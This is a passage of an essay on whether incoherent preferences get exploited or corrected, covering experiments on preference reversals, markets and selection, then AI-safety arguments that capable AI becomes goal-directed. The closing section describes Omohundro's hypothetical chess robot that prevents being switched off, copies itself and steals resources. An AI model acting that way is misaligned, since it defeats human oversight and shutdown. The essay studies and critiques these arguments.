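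Few people accept a binding offer that puts their own money at risk. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines an account that paid no interest. Those who signed up would take a urine test after six months and forfeit their money to charity if they failed. Only 11 per cent signed up. Yet the smokers who received the offer, including those who turned it down, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than smokers who received no offer, and a difference remained in a surprise test after a year.

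If the offer helped only those who signed, it made about 27 in every 100 of them stop smoking, which is a large effect. The low take-up is harder to interpret, because some smokers did not want to stop and others may have guessed, perhaps correctly, that they would lose their money.

### Paying for visits that never happen

DellaVigna and Malmendier studied 7,752 members of three American health clubs in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006). Members who paid a flat fee of more than $70 a month spent over $17 per visit on average, although a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 per visit. Eighty per cent of monthly members would have saved money by paying for each visit. At first sight, these members seem to have paid extra to bind themselves to going.

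*Behavioral Theories II* treats this as some evidence of commitment. Paying $10 at the door gives people an excuse to stay at home, so someone who knows her own weakness might sensibly pay extra for a flat-fee contract that makes each visit free. But members also expected to go 9.5 times a month and actually went 4.17 times. At 9.5 visits, a monthly fee of $70 to $85 comes to about $7 to $9 a visit, so the contract would have seemed cheaper than paying at the door to anyone who believed the forecast.

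Members were also slow to leave. On average, 2.3 full months passed between their last visit and the end of the contract. People on monthly contracts, which they could cancel at any time, were 17 per cent more likely to stay beyond a year than those who had signed up for a year at a lower price. If they had understood their own habits, they would probably not have paid extra each month for the right to cancel. DellaVigna and Malmendier therefore favour the explanation they find simplest, that people are overconfident about either their self-control or how efficiently they will deal with chores, though they accept that pressure from sales staff could explain most of their findings.

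*Behavioral Theories II* objects that people have watched themselves procrastinate all their lives and are more likely to be wrong about something unfamiliar, such as how much trouble it is to cancel. That mistake may explain some of the delay in canceling, but not why members expected to come more than twice as often as they did.

The gym example resembles the canteen with two fees more closely than any of the food experiments do. A member pays in advance for the healthy plan, then drops it and keeps paying. On average, members who paid the full price could have saved about $600 of the roughly $1,400 they paid in fees. They lost this money because they wrongly forecast their own behaviour when choosing from an ordinary price list, without anyone offering them a clever series of trades.

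### Changing plans after a draw

Risk can cause the same kind of reversal as delay. *Behavioral Theories II* gives a version of Allais's problem in dollars. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, but they prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. These preferences break independence in the same way as the choices in Israeli pounds.

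We can turn each question into a game in which she draws one ticket from a hat containing 89 white tickets and 11 red ones. A white ticket ends the game, paying $1 million in the first game and nothing in the second. If she draws a red ticket, she chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million and a 1 in 11 chance of nothing. In each game, planning to take the certain million or planning to gamble gives her the same chances as the corresponding option in the original question.

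Before the draw, the Allais chooser plans to take the million in the first game and to gamble in the second. Once she holds a red ticket, she faces the same two options in both games. If she thinks only about what lies ahead, she will choose the same way in both, so she must abandon one of her plans. Suppose she prefers the certain million. She then drops the gamble in the second game, even though she had planned to gamble in exactly this case, where she draws a red ticket. A trader can charge her for arranging the gamble beforehand and again for cancelling it, as in the weak money pump.

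The economist Peter Hammond turned this into a general argument for independence in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988). He made two main assumptions about decision trees. The first is that the agent cares only about the final results and their chances, not about how a tree arranges them. The second, called decision-tree separability, is that at any point she chooses as if the tree began there.

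Suppose she would choose A over B. A decision tree gives her a choice between A and B with probability q, and otherwise gives her C. The second assumption implies that she takes A if she reaches the choice. The first then implies that she also prefers "A with probability q, otherwise C" to "B with probability q, otherwise C" when she chooses between them directly. Since q and C could be anything, her preferences satisfy independence. If they also satisfy continuity, she maximises expected utility.

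Mark Machina, another economist, rejected the second assumption in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty* (1989). In his best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child. Her daughter wins the toss. Her son points out that she prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat, and asks her to toss again. She tells him that he has had his chance. Her reply seems sensible, but it depends on a risk that is now over.

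Machina's chooser treats the white tickets in the same way. Even when holding a red ticket, she counts the 89 per cent risk she ran as part of the prospect she is judging. In the second game she still compares a 10 per cent chance of $5 million with an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, so she gambles as planned and the trader earns nothing from a cancellation.

McClennen's resolute chooser also gambles, but only because she planned to. She might well take the million if she were choosing afresh. A sophisticated chooser who can do neither will foresee that she would take the million, and may pay someone to commit her to the gamble in advance.

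Both replies successfully defend the Allais chooser against the charge that she must lose money, but they also make her harder to predict. To predict what Hammond's agent will choose, we need to know only the options in front of her, whereas for Machina's we also need to know which risks she has already run, and it is unclear how far back to go. Every card player has run many risks before she sits down to play, and presumably most of them should not affect how she plays.

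Real people often seem to violate Hammond's first assumption instead. Kahneman and Tversky gave 141 students a two-stage version of their question about 3,000 and 4,000 pounds. The first stage had a 75 per cent chance of ending the game with nothing. Before the game began, the students had to choose what they would get if they reached the second stage, either 3,000 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. The overall chances were again 25 per cent of 3,000 and 20 per cent of 4,000, but this time 78 per cent of the students picked the 3,000.

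These students apparently ignored the first stage and planned as if they had already survived it. Someone who does this has no reason to change her plan later, so she is safe from the trader even though her choices in the two versions don't match. But not everyone plans this way. In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect* (1998), Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found that people who had to commit before the first draw chose differently from people who chose after it. To exploit an Allais chooser, a trader would therefore have to know how she thinks about the draw as well as which lotteries she prefers.

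## Whether losses, markets and reflection make choices more coherent

The traders in the examples so far have been imaginary, but several experimenters have taken money from people whose choices conflicted. They mostly used preference reversals, in which someone chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet she turned down.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic first reported such reversals in 1971. In one pair of bets, the safe bet had 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and one of losing $1, while the long shot had 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and 25 of losing $1.50. Each is worth about $3.85 on average. According to Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, people in the first experiment chose the safe bet but set a higher selling price for the long shot in 42.5 per cent of cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1 per cent. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found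 the same pattern among gamblers who staked their own money in a Las Vegas casino. They thought people setting a price start from the prize and don't lower it enough for the risk, whereas people choosing between bets give more weight to the chances.

Suppose a woman prices the long shot at $5.50 and the safe bet at $4, then chooses the safe bet. Her prices imply that she considers the long shot as good as $5.50 and the safe bet as good as $4. Since she prefers $5.50 to $4, by transitivity she should choose the long shot. Either her preferences break transitivity, or she has no single ranking and her answer depends on whether she is asked to price the bets or choose between them.

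### Pumping people in the laboratory

Suppose someone prices a long shot at $5.50 and a safe bet at $4, but prefers the safe bet when choosing between them. A trader can sell her the long shot for $5.50, let her swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for $4, leaving her with no bet and $1.50 less. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, introduced this kind of trade to the study of preference reversals. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, forced people through the losing trades each time their choices and prices conflicted.

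*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reports that people in Chu and Chu's experiment quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and that they carried this over to new pairs of bets. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) found that this learning even extended to hypothetical lotteries over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People mostly became consistent by lowering their prices for long shots.

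But in 2007 Cherry and Shogren got similar effects by explaining money pumps with made-up examples, without anyone losing anything. This suggests that people changed their answers because they saw how the answers were connected, and that a loss is only one way to show them the connection.

Most losses outside the laboratory reveal incoherent preferences much less clearly than those in Chu and Chu's experiment, where participants lost money within minutes of giving the answers that caused the loss. Loomes and colleagues observe that ordinary people meet such obvious money pumps mainly in confidence tricks, and probably protect themselves with simple habits, such as ignoring strangers who make offers at the door. Like a diet, such a habit settles many choices at once, but it doesn't change the preferences behind them.

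The philosopher Nick Beckstead similarly observes in his dissertation that we never hear of people losing their savings to a money pump. He thinks the most likely reason is that people who foresee one either change their preferences or stop acting on some of them. Only the first response makes their preferences coherent. Chu and Chu prevented the second by compelling people to trade, so their experiment probably exaggerates how much exploitation would increase coherence among people who can refuse to trade.

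The losses from reversals may also be too small to notice. The economist Glenn Harrison calculated that inconsistent answers in one of the standard experiments cost people an average of 0.64 cents per decision, or about 12 cents if the experimenter played out that decision. Braga replies that these figures could be far too low, because Harrison had to assume that people priced the safe bet correctly and that consistent answers cost nothing. Braga suspects that people fail to see any cost, rather than seeing it and deciding to ignore it. In that case, larger losses would help only if people could also tell what had caused them.

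### Watching the bets play out

People may become more consistent just by seeing how bets turn out. In *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal*, Kim and Hoffman (2015) had people watch the lotteries several times before making any choices, and found that preference reversals disappeared.

*The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* (Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, 2013) reports a weaker effect. Across earlier studies, people reversed in 40.9 per cent of cases when the bets were hypothetical, and in 36.2 per cent when the experimenters played the bets and paid out the winnings. The rate of reversals hardly fell, but their pattern changed. Berg and colleagues describe this pattern with a model in which each person has a stable preference but sometimes makes a mistake. A share q of people prefer the safe bet. Everyone picks the wrong bet with probability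 r when choosing, and ranks the bets wrongly with probability s when pricing.

Let a be the share of cases in which the safe bet comes out ahead on both tasks, and d the share in which the long shot does. Let b be the share of ordinary reversals, with the safe bet chosen and the long shot priced higher, and c the share of opposite reversals. The model implies that

q(1 − q) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

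Since q is between 0 and 1, the left side can't exceed 0.25. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment the right side is about 0.29, so stable preferences with random mistakes can't produce those answers exactly, whatever the error rates. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott hoped to discredit the psychologists' finding, but confirmed it in 1979. In their version with real payments, the right side is about 0.11, so the model fits, with 12 per cent of people preferring the safe bet.

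Berg and colleagues found that people's answers were compatible with the model when the bets were played, even if nobody was paid. They suggest that people use the results to keep score. Paying people brought their answers even closer to the model. This is some evidence that stakes and feedback bring out a stable preference. But to fit Grether and Plott's data, the model has to treat about 32 per cent of choices and 8 per cent of price rankings as mistakes. A trader would still have many chances to profit from people who make that many mistakes.

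### Competition protects people without changing them

Competition among traders can eliminate the losses. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in a competitive equilibrium no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with. This holds for any beliefs about what she will do later, and for any time preferences in which her utility is a sum of separate amounts for each period.

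Competition could remove the profit from a person's change of mind without changing her choices. Suppose a canteen charges a woman on a diet 0.5 to order salad and another 0.5 to swap it for cake, and that neither service costs the canteen anything. A rival could charge 0.4 for each and still make 0.8, a third canteen could undercut the rival, and so on until both services were free. The woman would still order salad and then swap it for cake.

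The same reasoning covers any series of trades. When everyone can trade at the same prices without fees, what she gives up in each trade is worth exactly what she gets. If she ended up with less of one good and no more of any other, her goods would be worth less than before, and somebody else would have made a sure profit. Others would offer her slightly better terms to get a share of that profit, until none was left.

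The theorem only rules out her losing money without consuming anything in return. She may still spend her savings in a way that she regrets. The theorem also assumes competition, since a canteen with no rivals could go on charging her.

If changing an order costs each kitchen 0.1 in extra work, competition can't push the fee below 0.1. She could then pay 0.1 for the salad and 0.1 for the swap, losing 0.2 with no gain, but only if she wrongly expected to eat the salad. Yariv and Laibson (2004), in an earlier version of the paper, conclude more generally that with transaction costs, sure losses are plausible only for people who misjudge their own future behaviour. The gym members who overestimated their visits and found cancelling a nuisance seem to fit both conditions.

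Even if nobody in a competitive market trades into a sure loss, people's preferences may still be incoherent. The earlier version adds that, under mild conditions, a standard model with consistent time preferences can explain any set of demands in a market, although it will predict poorly in other markets if people's preferences are actually inconsistent. Competition also gives us less reason to expect people to become more coherent, because someone who loses nothing when she changes her mind doesn't learn from it.

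### What people learn from prices

Even without money pumps, regular trading seems to reduce one kind of inconsistency but leave another in place. Many experiments have measured the gap between what people will pay for something and what they demand to give it up. Someone with one betting price should have no such gap, except a small one because owning the thing makes her richer. John List found in 2003 that the gap was smallest among the sports-card traders with the most experience. But in his earlier study, people valued a set of cards less when he added three poor ones, and professional dealers made this mistake too.

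Loomes and colleagues describe how a market could correct people's mistakes, which they call market discipline. Suppose a mug is worth £3 to a woman, but she offers £5 for it in an auction where all buyers pay the same price. If the price is £4, she pays more than the mug is worth to her, which gives her a reason to offer less next time. If the price is £6, she doesn't get the mug, and if it is £2, she pays less than the mug is worth to her, so in both cases her mistake costs her nothing. The market therefore corrects only mistakes that lead to a bad trade at the going price. Prices may become orderly while people who rarely trade near them stay as inconsistent as before.

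People might also move their bids or asking prices towards the last price they saw, without learning anything about what the goods are worth to them. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden call this shaping in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*. It can make buying and selling prices converge in an auction even if nobody has corrected a mistake. In a second-price auction with ten buyers, the price is the second-highest bid, which is above most people's bids, so shaping would raise them. With ten sellers, the price is the second-lowest asking price, so shaping would lower most people's asking prices.

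In 2001, Jack Knetsch, Fang-Fang Tang and Richard Thaler used repeated auctions of coffee mugs to test whether people were discovering what a mug was worth to them. In second-price auctions, the gap between buyers' offers and sellers' demands narrowed over the rounds, as many others had found. When they used the ninth price instead, which is low among buyers and high among sellers, buyers lowered their offers, sellers raised their demands, and the gap grew. If people had been discovering a mug's worth to them, changing from the second price to the ninth should not have made the gap widen instead of narrow.

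To separate learning from shaping, Loomes and colleagues used the median price, which on average pulls buyers and sellers neither up nor down. They put 175 students into groups of five or seven to trade two bets, a 19 per cent chance of £18 and an 81 per cent chance of £4, and repeated each auction six times. At the end, the students chose between the bets. By the last round, the market gap between buying and selling prices was no longer statistically significant, though individual students' own buying and selling prices still differed.

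Preference reversals were more stubborn:

| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Selling: chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | 49 | 42 |
| Selling: the opposite reversal | 10 | 19 |
| Buying: chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | 39 | 41 |
| Buying: the opposite reversal | 10 | 12 |

When people stated selling prices, their reversals were split more evenly between the two directions after six rounds, but the total number rose from 59 to 61. That rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that repeated markets uncover coherent preferences.

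Later experiments disagree about whether market prices shape people's valuations. In *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?* (2016), Isoni, Brooks and colleagues shifted people's valuations, and the market price with them, by changing what people expected the price to be. In *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones* (2009), Braga, Humphrey and Starmer found little sign that people moved towards past prices, but clear signs that they cut their offers after a bad result. At first this removed the usual preference reversals, but with more rounds people kept cutting their offers and began to show the opposite reversal.

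Braga and colleagues' result is more damaging to the tendency reading, on which behaviour moves towards coherence over time. A long shot usually loses, so someone who cuts her price after each loss will cut it often. Her price will at some point agree with her choice, but nothing stops it from falling further. Shaping can at least produce stable prices, because people who have all moved to the market price have no reason to move again. But that price could be as arbitrary as the ones Ariely and colleagues produced with social security numbers, an effect they also found in repeated markets.

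### Second thoughts

Reflection can make a person's choices more coherent without a trader or a market, but the person has to notice a conflict and mind it. An interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic shows that someone can notice a conflict without minding it. A male student had three times chosen a bet with 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points over one with 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600, yet he had priced the first at 400 points and the second at about 550.

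Lichtenstein first told him that his answers conflicted, and he agreed that this was strange, but it didn't bother him. She then took him through the money pump. He paid her 550 points for the long shot, swapped it for the safe bet and sold that back to her for 401. He saw at once that he had lost 149 points, laughed, and conceded that his pattern of answers "ain't so good".

The student was willing to change something, but he still couldn't find a way to make his price and his choice consistent that seemed right to him. If he cut his price for the long shot to 399, he would look rational, but he didn't think the bet was worth so little. If he chose the long shot instead, he would be less happy playing it. The interview covers one student under friendly pressure from a persistent researcher, so we can't tell from it how common this is. It does show that a person can understand a money pump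 and still have no coherent underlying preferences.

Larger studies have tested whether people revise choices that violate the independence axiom. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people problems like Allais's, in which the usual choices violate the axiom, along with written arguments for and against it. Most people kept their choices after reading the opposing argument. They apparently didn't regard the violation as a mistake, or at least the written argument didn't persuade them that it was.

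Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck reached a more favourable result in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They asked people which rules they wanted their decisions to follow, with a financial reason to answer honestly, and then had them choose between lotteries. When a choice broke a rule that someone had accepted, the researchers pointed out the conflict and let her change either the choice or the rule. Many people accepted the standard axioms, and many revised their choices to fit.

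Slovic and Tversky's participants were defending their choices against somebody else's argument, while Nielsen and Rehbeck's had already endorsed the rule. Being shown a conflict may also have felt to them like an instruction to fix it. Reflection therefore seems able to produce coherence when people accept the rule in the abstract, see that they have broken it, and care more about the rule than about the particular choice, but few everyday choices meet all three conditions.

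### Why move towards coherence and not away

Grace, who had AI systems in mind, has asked why incoherent preferences should give someone a reason to make them coherent. Suppose a man considers an apple exactly as good as $1 and also as good as $2. He will give up $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1. If he finds every trade acceptable, losing the dollar is acceptable to him too. By repeating such trades, he can reach almost any combination of apples and money without making a trade he minds. Taken together, his preferences then give him as much reason to become less coherent as to become more coherent.

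Grace points out that real people aren't in this position, because slightly incoherent people don't feel indifferent between everything. The man would rather have $2 than $1 when he compares them directly, and he would surely trust that comparison more than the one he made by way of an apple. This gives him a reason to revise his price for apples. The student in the interview had no such reason to revise one answer rather than another, because he trusted his choice and both his prices about equally.

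Beliefs are easier to improve than preferences because they can be more or less accurate. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Julia Staffel argues that for any incoherent set of credences, some small step towards coherence is certain to make them more accurate and also reduces the sure loss an opponent could impose.

The picnicker has a credence of 0.51 in rain and 0.51 in no rain. We can measure her inaccuracy by the Brier score, which squares the gap between each credence and the truth (1 or 0) and adds the results. Her score is 0.49² + 0.51² = 0.5002 whether or not it rains. Lowering both credences to 0.50 makes them coherent and reduces the score to 0.5, while raising both to 0.52 makes them less coherent and increases it to 0.5008. These scores are also the same whether or not it rains.

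In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek objects that a smaller sure loss is a poor measure of how useful credences are. In his example, Joshua knows that a coin has a 20 per cent chance of landing heads, but his credence is 0.2 in both heads and tails. An opponent can therefore guarantee a profit of 0.3 per unit staked against him. Moving towards the nearest coherent credences, 0.5 and 0.5, is certain to make him more accurate and harder to exploit, but it also moves his credence in heads away from the known chance.

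It may also make him choose worse. Suppose he has two options. The first gives him 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, and the second gives him −1 for heads and 6 for tails. Using his credence of 0.2 in heads, he calculates that the second option is worth 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 6 = 4.6 and the first 3.8, so he correctly takes the second. Once his credence in heads rises above one-third, he switches to the first. He would do better to keep his credence in heads at 0.2 and raise his credence in tails to 0.8. Even if he stopped at 0.794, and so remained open to a tiny sure loss, he would choose better than with the coherent pair of 0.5 and 0.5.

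Staffel doesn't claim to tell people which step to take, and Konek thinks a small change can save her argument. He replaces the sure loss with a credence's average shortfall across many possible decisions. Some step towards coherence is then certain to improve both accuracy and decisions, provided that the measures used for the two are similar enough. He proves this for credences in a single event and its opposite. He also gives two respectable measures that don't meet this condition, and for credences of 0.9 and 0.2, no step is certain to improve both. He doesn't fully defend the condition.

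A bigger problem for predicting behaviour is that people may not take a good step even when one exists. To identify the step, someone would have to notice that her credences were incoherent, and by then she could usually correct them outright. A weather forecaster who receives regular scores might move in the right direction without noticing the incoherence, but she would be learning mainly about the weather. Joshua's case shows that what an agent has learned about the world can matter more than the shortest route to coherence.

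### Which traders survive

Markets could become more coherent even if no individual did, because traders who choose badly lose money to those who choose well. Lawrence Blume and David Easley's *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) models complete markets, where people can trade a claim on every possible event, and assumes that the total amount of goods stays within fixed limits. In this model, among equally patient traders, those with the most accurate beliefs end up with nearly all the wealth, whatever their attitudes to risk.

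This can happen quickly. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days, and two traders each divide their wealth every day between tickets on rain and tickets on no rain, in proportion to their credences. The first trader's credence in rain is 0.3 and the second's is 0.5. On a wet day, the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's is multiplied by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. On a dry day, it is multiplied by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. Over 100 days with 30 wet ones, the ratio grows by a factor of 0.6³⁰ × 1.4⁷⁰, or roughly 3,750.

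The trader who lost nearly all her wealth was coherent. Her credences in rain and no rain summed to 1, and nobody made a Dutch book against her. Blume and Easley's traders all maximise expected utility, so their result is about which coherent beliefs survive. A trader whose credences were slightly incoherent but close to the true frequency of rain could outlast a coherent trader whose credences were less accurate, unless somebody exploited her incoherence directly.

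A trader with worse beliefs can also survive if she is patient enough to save more. In the example, she would need to keep about 9 per cent more of her wealth each day than her rival to offset her error. Blume and Easley show that when markets are incomplete, traders with wrong beliefs may drive out those with correct ones, for instance because their error leads them to save more. Selection also takes time, and new traders keep arriving with fresh money and untested beliefs.

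### When inconsistent choices do better

Natural selection has acted for much longer than any market, and in some conditions it favours choices that look incoherent. Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer showed in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (2007) that an animal can choose A over B, B over C and C over A because this gives it the best chance of surviving and reproducing.

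Their explanation is that an option the animal doesn't take today may still be there tomorrow. Suppose a bird must choose between a rich but unreliable food source and a poor but steady one. It can risk trying the unreliable source because it can fall back on the steady one after a run of bad luck. If the alternative were also unreliable, the same gamble might be too dangerous. The value of each source depends on which other source is available, so when three sources are offered two at a time, the best choices can form a cycle.

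An observer who recorded only the food sources would find a violation of transitivity, but one who recorded the bird's chances of survival would find none, since it takes the better chance every time. Whether the choices are intransitive depends on what counts as an option, as with Maurice's two ways of staying at home. Here, though, the biologist can test the distinction independently by taking away the fallback and seeing whether the bird's choice changes as the model predicts.

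Errors inside the decision maker can also make inconsistency useful. Konstantinos Tsetsos and colleagues argued in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making* (2016) that people comparing two streams of numbers give less weight to whichever number is lower at each moment. Suppose someone halves the lower number in each pair before adding up, and compares these three options, which all sum to 6:

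- A: 3, 2, 1
- B: 2, 1, 3
- C: 1, 3, 2

Option A scores 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 5.5 against B, which scores 1 + 0.5 + 3 = 4.5. By the same arithmetic, B beats C and C beats A, each by 5.5 to 4.5. Tsetsos and colleagues found cycles of this kind in an experiment.

This habit can help people whose final comparison is unreliable. If one option shows 3, 3, 2 and the other 2, 2, 1, the totals are 8 and 5. Halving the lower numbers changes the totals to 8 and 2.5, which widens the gap from 3 to 5.5. An error of 4 in comparing the totals could reverse the ranking with the original gap, but not with the wider one. Participants whose final comparisons seemed noisier also discounted the lower numbers more, as we would expect if the habit compensates for that noise.

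Andrew Howes and colleagues made a related argument in *Why contextual preference reversals maximize expected value* (2016). People often change their choice between two options when someone adds a third that nobody wants. If they can only estimate each option's value roughly, comparing the two with the third tells them more about both, so it can be sensible to let the third option affect their choice.

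None of this would help an agent that could add without error. If someone choosing between (3, 3, 1) and (2, 2, 4) halves the lower number in each pair, she scores the first option at 6.5 and the second at 6. She therefore takes the first, although its true total is 7 and the second's is 8. If she could compare the totals reliably, she would do better to weight every number equally, and her choices would then be transitive.

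## The argument from coherence to goal-directed AI

A computer adds numbers more reliably than a person, so an AI system should have less use for habits that compensate for errors in arithmetic. Several writers on AI safety go much further and argue that a sufficiently capable AI system will lose its incoherent preferences, and will then pursue some goal so consistently that people may find the system hard to control.

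### A robot that wants to play chess

Omohundro (2008) set out an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. He uses "drive" to mean a tendency that a system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to copy itself to other machines and steal resources, since both would help it play more chess.

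The example assumes that the robot has one clear goal. Omohundro thinks advanced systems will develop one, because an agent that doesn't act as if it maximises expected utility can lose resources without getting anything it values in return. Competitors and natural selection put pressure only on flaws that somebody is currently exploiting. A machine that can examine and rewrite its own code could also look for flaws that nobody has exploited yet, and he expects it to remove them unless fixing them would take too many resources.

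Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument further. Their combined case runs roughly as follows:

1. If an agent does not act as if it maximises expected utility, some series of choices will cost it something it values and give it nothing in return.
2. A capable AI system, or whoever builds and trains it, will notice such losses and remove their cause if that is cheap enough.
3. A capable AI system will therefore act, at least approximately, as if it maximises expected utility.
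4. A system that acts this way pursues a goal, in the same ordinary sense as the chess robot.
5. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to stay switched on and gather resources.

The first step is a mathematical claim, and Thornley denies that any theorem proves it for every agent. The second step is a prediction about machines and engineers. *AI prediction case study 5* criticises Omohundro for moving too quickly from the first to the second, because a theorem about which agents can be exploited doesn't directly imply that an AI system will be driven to change.

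### A hospital with one budget

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) defends the first step with the example of Robert, a hospital administrator from a psychology experiment. Most participants were angry with Robert for even considering whether to spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy. Yudkowsky gives him a budget of $100 million and a long list of options. The transplant would save one life, a $100,000 dialysis machine would save three, and $10,000 of hygiene training for nurses would save about 100.

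Suppose Robert pays $1 million for the transplant, which saves one life, but turns down ten dialysis machines that would save 30 lives at about $33,000 per life. He could have saved 29 more lives with the same money. To rule out every such swap, he needs a single cut-off, such as $500,000 per life, and must take the options below it and refuse those above it. He can still buy both the training, at $100 per life, and the transplant, at $1 million, provided he has already bought everything in between.

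Yudkowsky adds that Robert may have to refuse a very good option that costs more than his whole budget, and that the last of his money may not divide neatly among the remaining options. Several cut-offs may fit his choices equally well. Robert also needn't have any figure in mind, since he could rearrange his spending until he saw no way to save more lives.

The example assumes that Robert wants to save as many lives as possible. If he cares more about children than about old people, counting lives alone doesn't show that he has made a mistake. Yudkowsky therefore turns to Alice, who has eight apples and one orange. She swaps all eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and another orange for three apples. She ends up with one orange and five apples, three fewer than she started with. Her first trade implies that an orange is worth at least four apples to her, and her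 later trades imply that it is worth at most two.

To call this a loss, we only have to assume that Alice would rather have more fruit, but a system without that preference would not have lost anything. Yudkowsky says in a footnote that his examples are intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not proofs of one.

### Being coherent and looking coherent

Yudkowsky claims that capable agents will be at least approximately coherent, and also that they will look coherent to people too weak to find their mistakes. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the other.

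Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* accepts that perfect coherence takes too much computing. Suppose someone asks an AI system how likely a difficult theorem is to be true, and it answers 40 per cent. He then asks how likely the theorem and a helpful lemma are to both be true. Thinking about the lemma leads the system to a proof of the theorem, so it answers 95 per cent. The two answers break the rule that "A and B" can't be more probable than A, although the system has only thought for longer and has received no new evidence about the world.

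Arbital therefore relies mainly on the claim about appearances. If a person can easily predict that a system will make a large, damaging mistake, then the system or its training process should also be able to find the mistake easily and remove it, leaving only mistakes that people can't predict.

This claim is more modest and more plausible. A chess novice can't say where a grandmaster will go wrong, so his best guess is that she will play good moves, even though a computer could find errors in most of her games. But he can know that she makes errors, because she sometimes loses. People who study AI systems can detect inconsistency more easily than the novice can detect errors, because they can put the same question to a system in several ways and compare the answers. This takes much less skill than predicting the inconsistency.

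Arbital also lists ways the argument could fail. Some inconsistencies may do no damage, so nothing would remove them. A training process may miss one kind of mistake. Engineers might also build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on a lot of hardware, and prevent it from modifying itself. The article advises against any safety plan that depends on advanced systems being coherent.

### Conflicts inside an agent

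Shah argues that maximising expected utility does not imply pursuing a goal, because any behaviour fits some utility function. Grace accepts that coherence forbids no behaviour, but replies that an agent can have an internal conflict even when an observer can explain everything it does, and that this conflict gives the agent a reason to change.

She compares two parked cars with a couple in each. The first couple are happy sitting there. The second couple are stuck because one of them wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. The cars look the same from outside, but we should expect the second to drive off once the couple settle their argument.

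In Grace's AI example, an assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 for less than he could have had for $5. We could invent a utility function that gives its highest score to exactly these three purchases. But suppose the assistant's choices come from wanting a better membership and wanting to save money, which it weighs differently in each comparison. It then has a reason to change, because it is wasting money it wants to save.

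Grace expects such changes to be small. An agent unsure whether a red ball was worth ten blue balls or fifteen might settle on twelve, but would be much less likely to develop a taste for one particular sequence of red and blue balls. It would also waste less, as a company does when it stops reversing its strategy with each new chief executive. She therefore thinks that removing conflicts will usually make an agent pursue its existing aims more effectively, and so look more goal-directed.

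An agent that consistently values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and at ten on other days has no conflict to remove. Its owner may still have a reason to change it. If he refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the agent buys him one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two together have done worse than they could have. The pressure to change the agent comes from the owner's preferences, and would make the agent more like him.

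AI Impacts lists four conditions for an agent to make itself more coherent. It must be able to detect the conflict in its preferences, the likely loss must be large enough to be worth its attention, the prospect of that loss must move it towards coherence, and it must be able to change its preferences. Most people fail the last condition at least some of the time. For example, someone may try to stop liking cake and find that they can't.

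Grace does not claim to know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still make Allais's choices. But she points out that computers have quickly learned things that took evolution far longer, so human history is a poor guide to how fast an AI system might change.

### Where the first goals come from

In the comments on Grace's post, Shah agreed that her argument works for an agent that already cares about fairly simple things. He had been arguing against a different claim, that a system must care about something because it is extremely intelligent. He could imagine a superintelligent expert system (a program that answers questions as a specialist would) that didn't care about anything. He also doubted that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about anything.

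Grace replied by distinguishing weak goals from strong ones. A system has weak goals if it has some drive towards something, at least sometimes, and strong goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. She had meant only that coherence pushes a system from weak goals towards strong ones. Shah said this made sense, but that he didn't know how strong the effect was. He considered the step from intelligence to weak goals the less secure part of the case for AI risk.

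Grace thinks the pressure is probably absent in a system with no goals. She does not know whether it becomes strong as soon as a system has slight goals, or only once the system pursues a goal almost all the time. Another commenter suggested that GPT-3 cares, in a broad sense, about following its prompt. If that counts as a weak goal, almost every useful program has one, and the argument depends almost entirely on how strong the pressure is for such systems.

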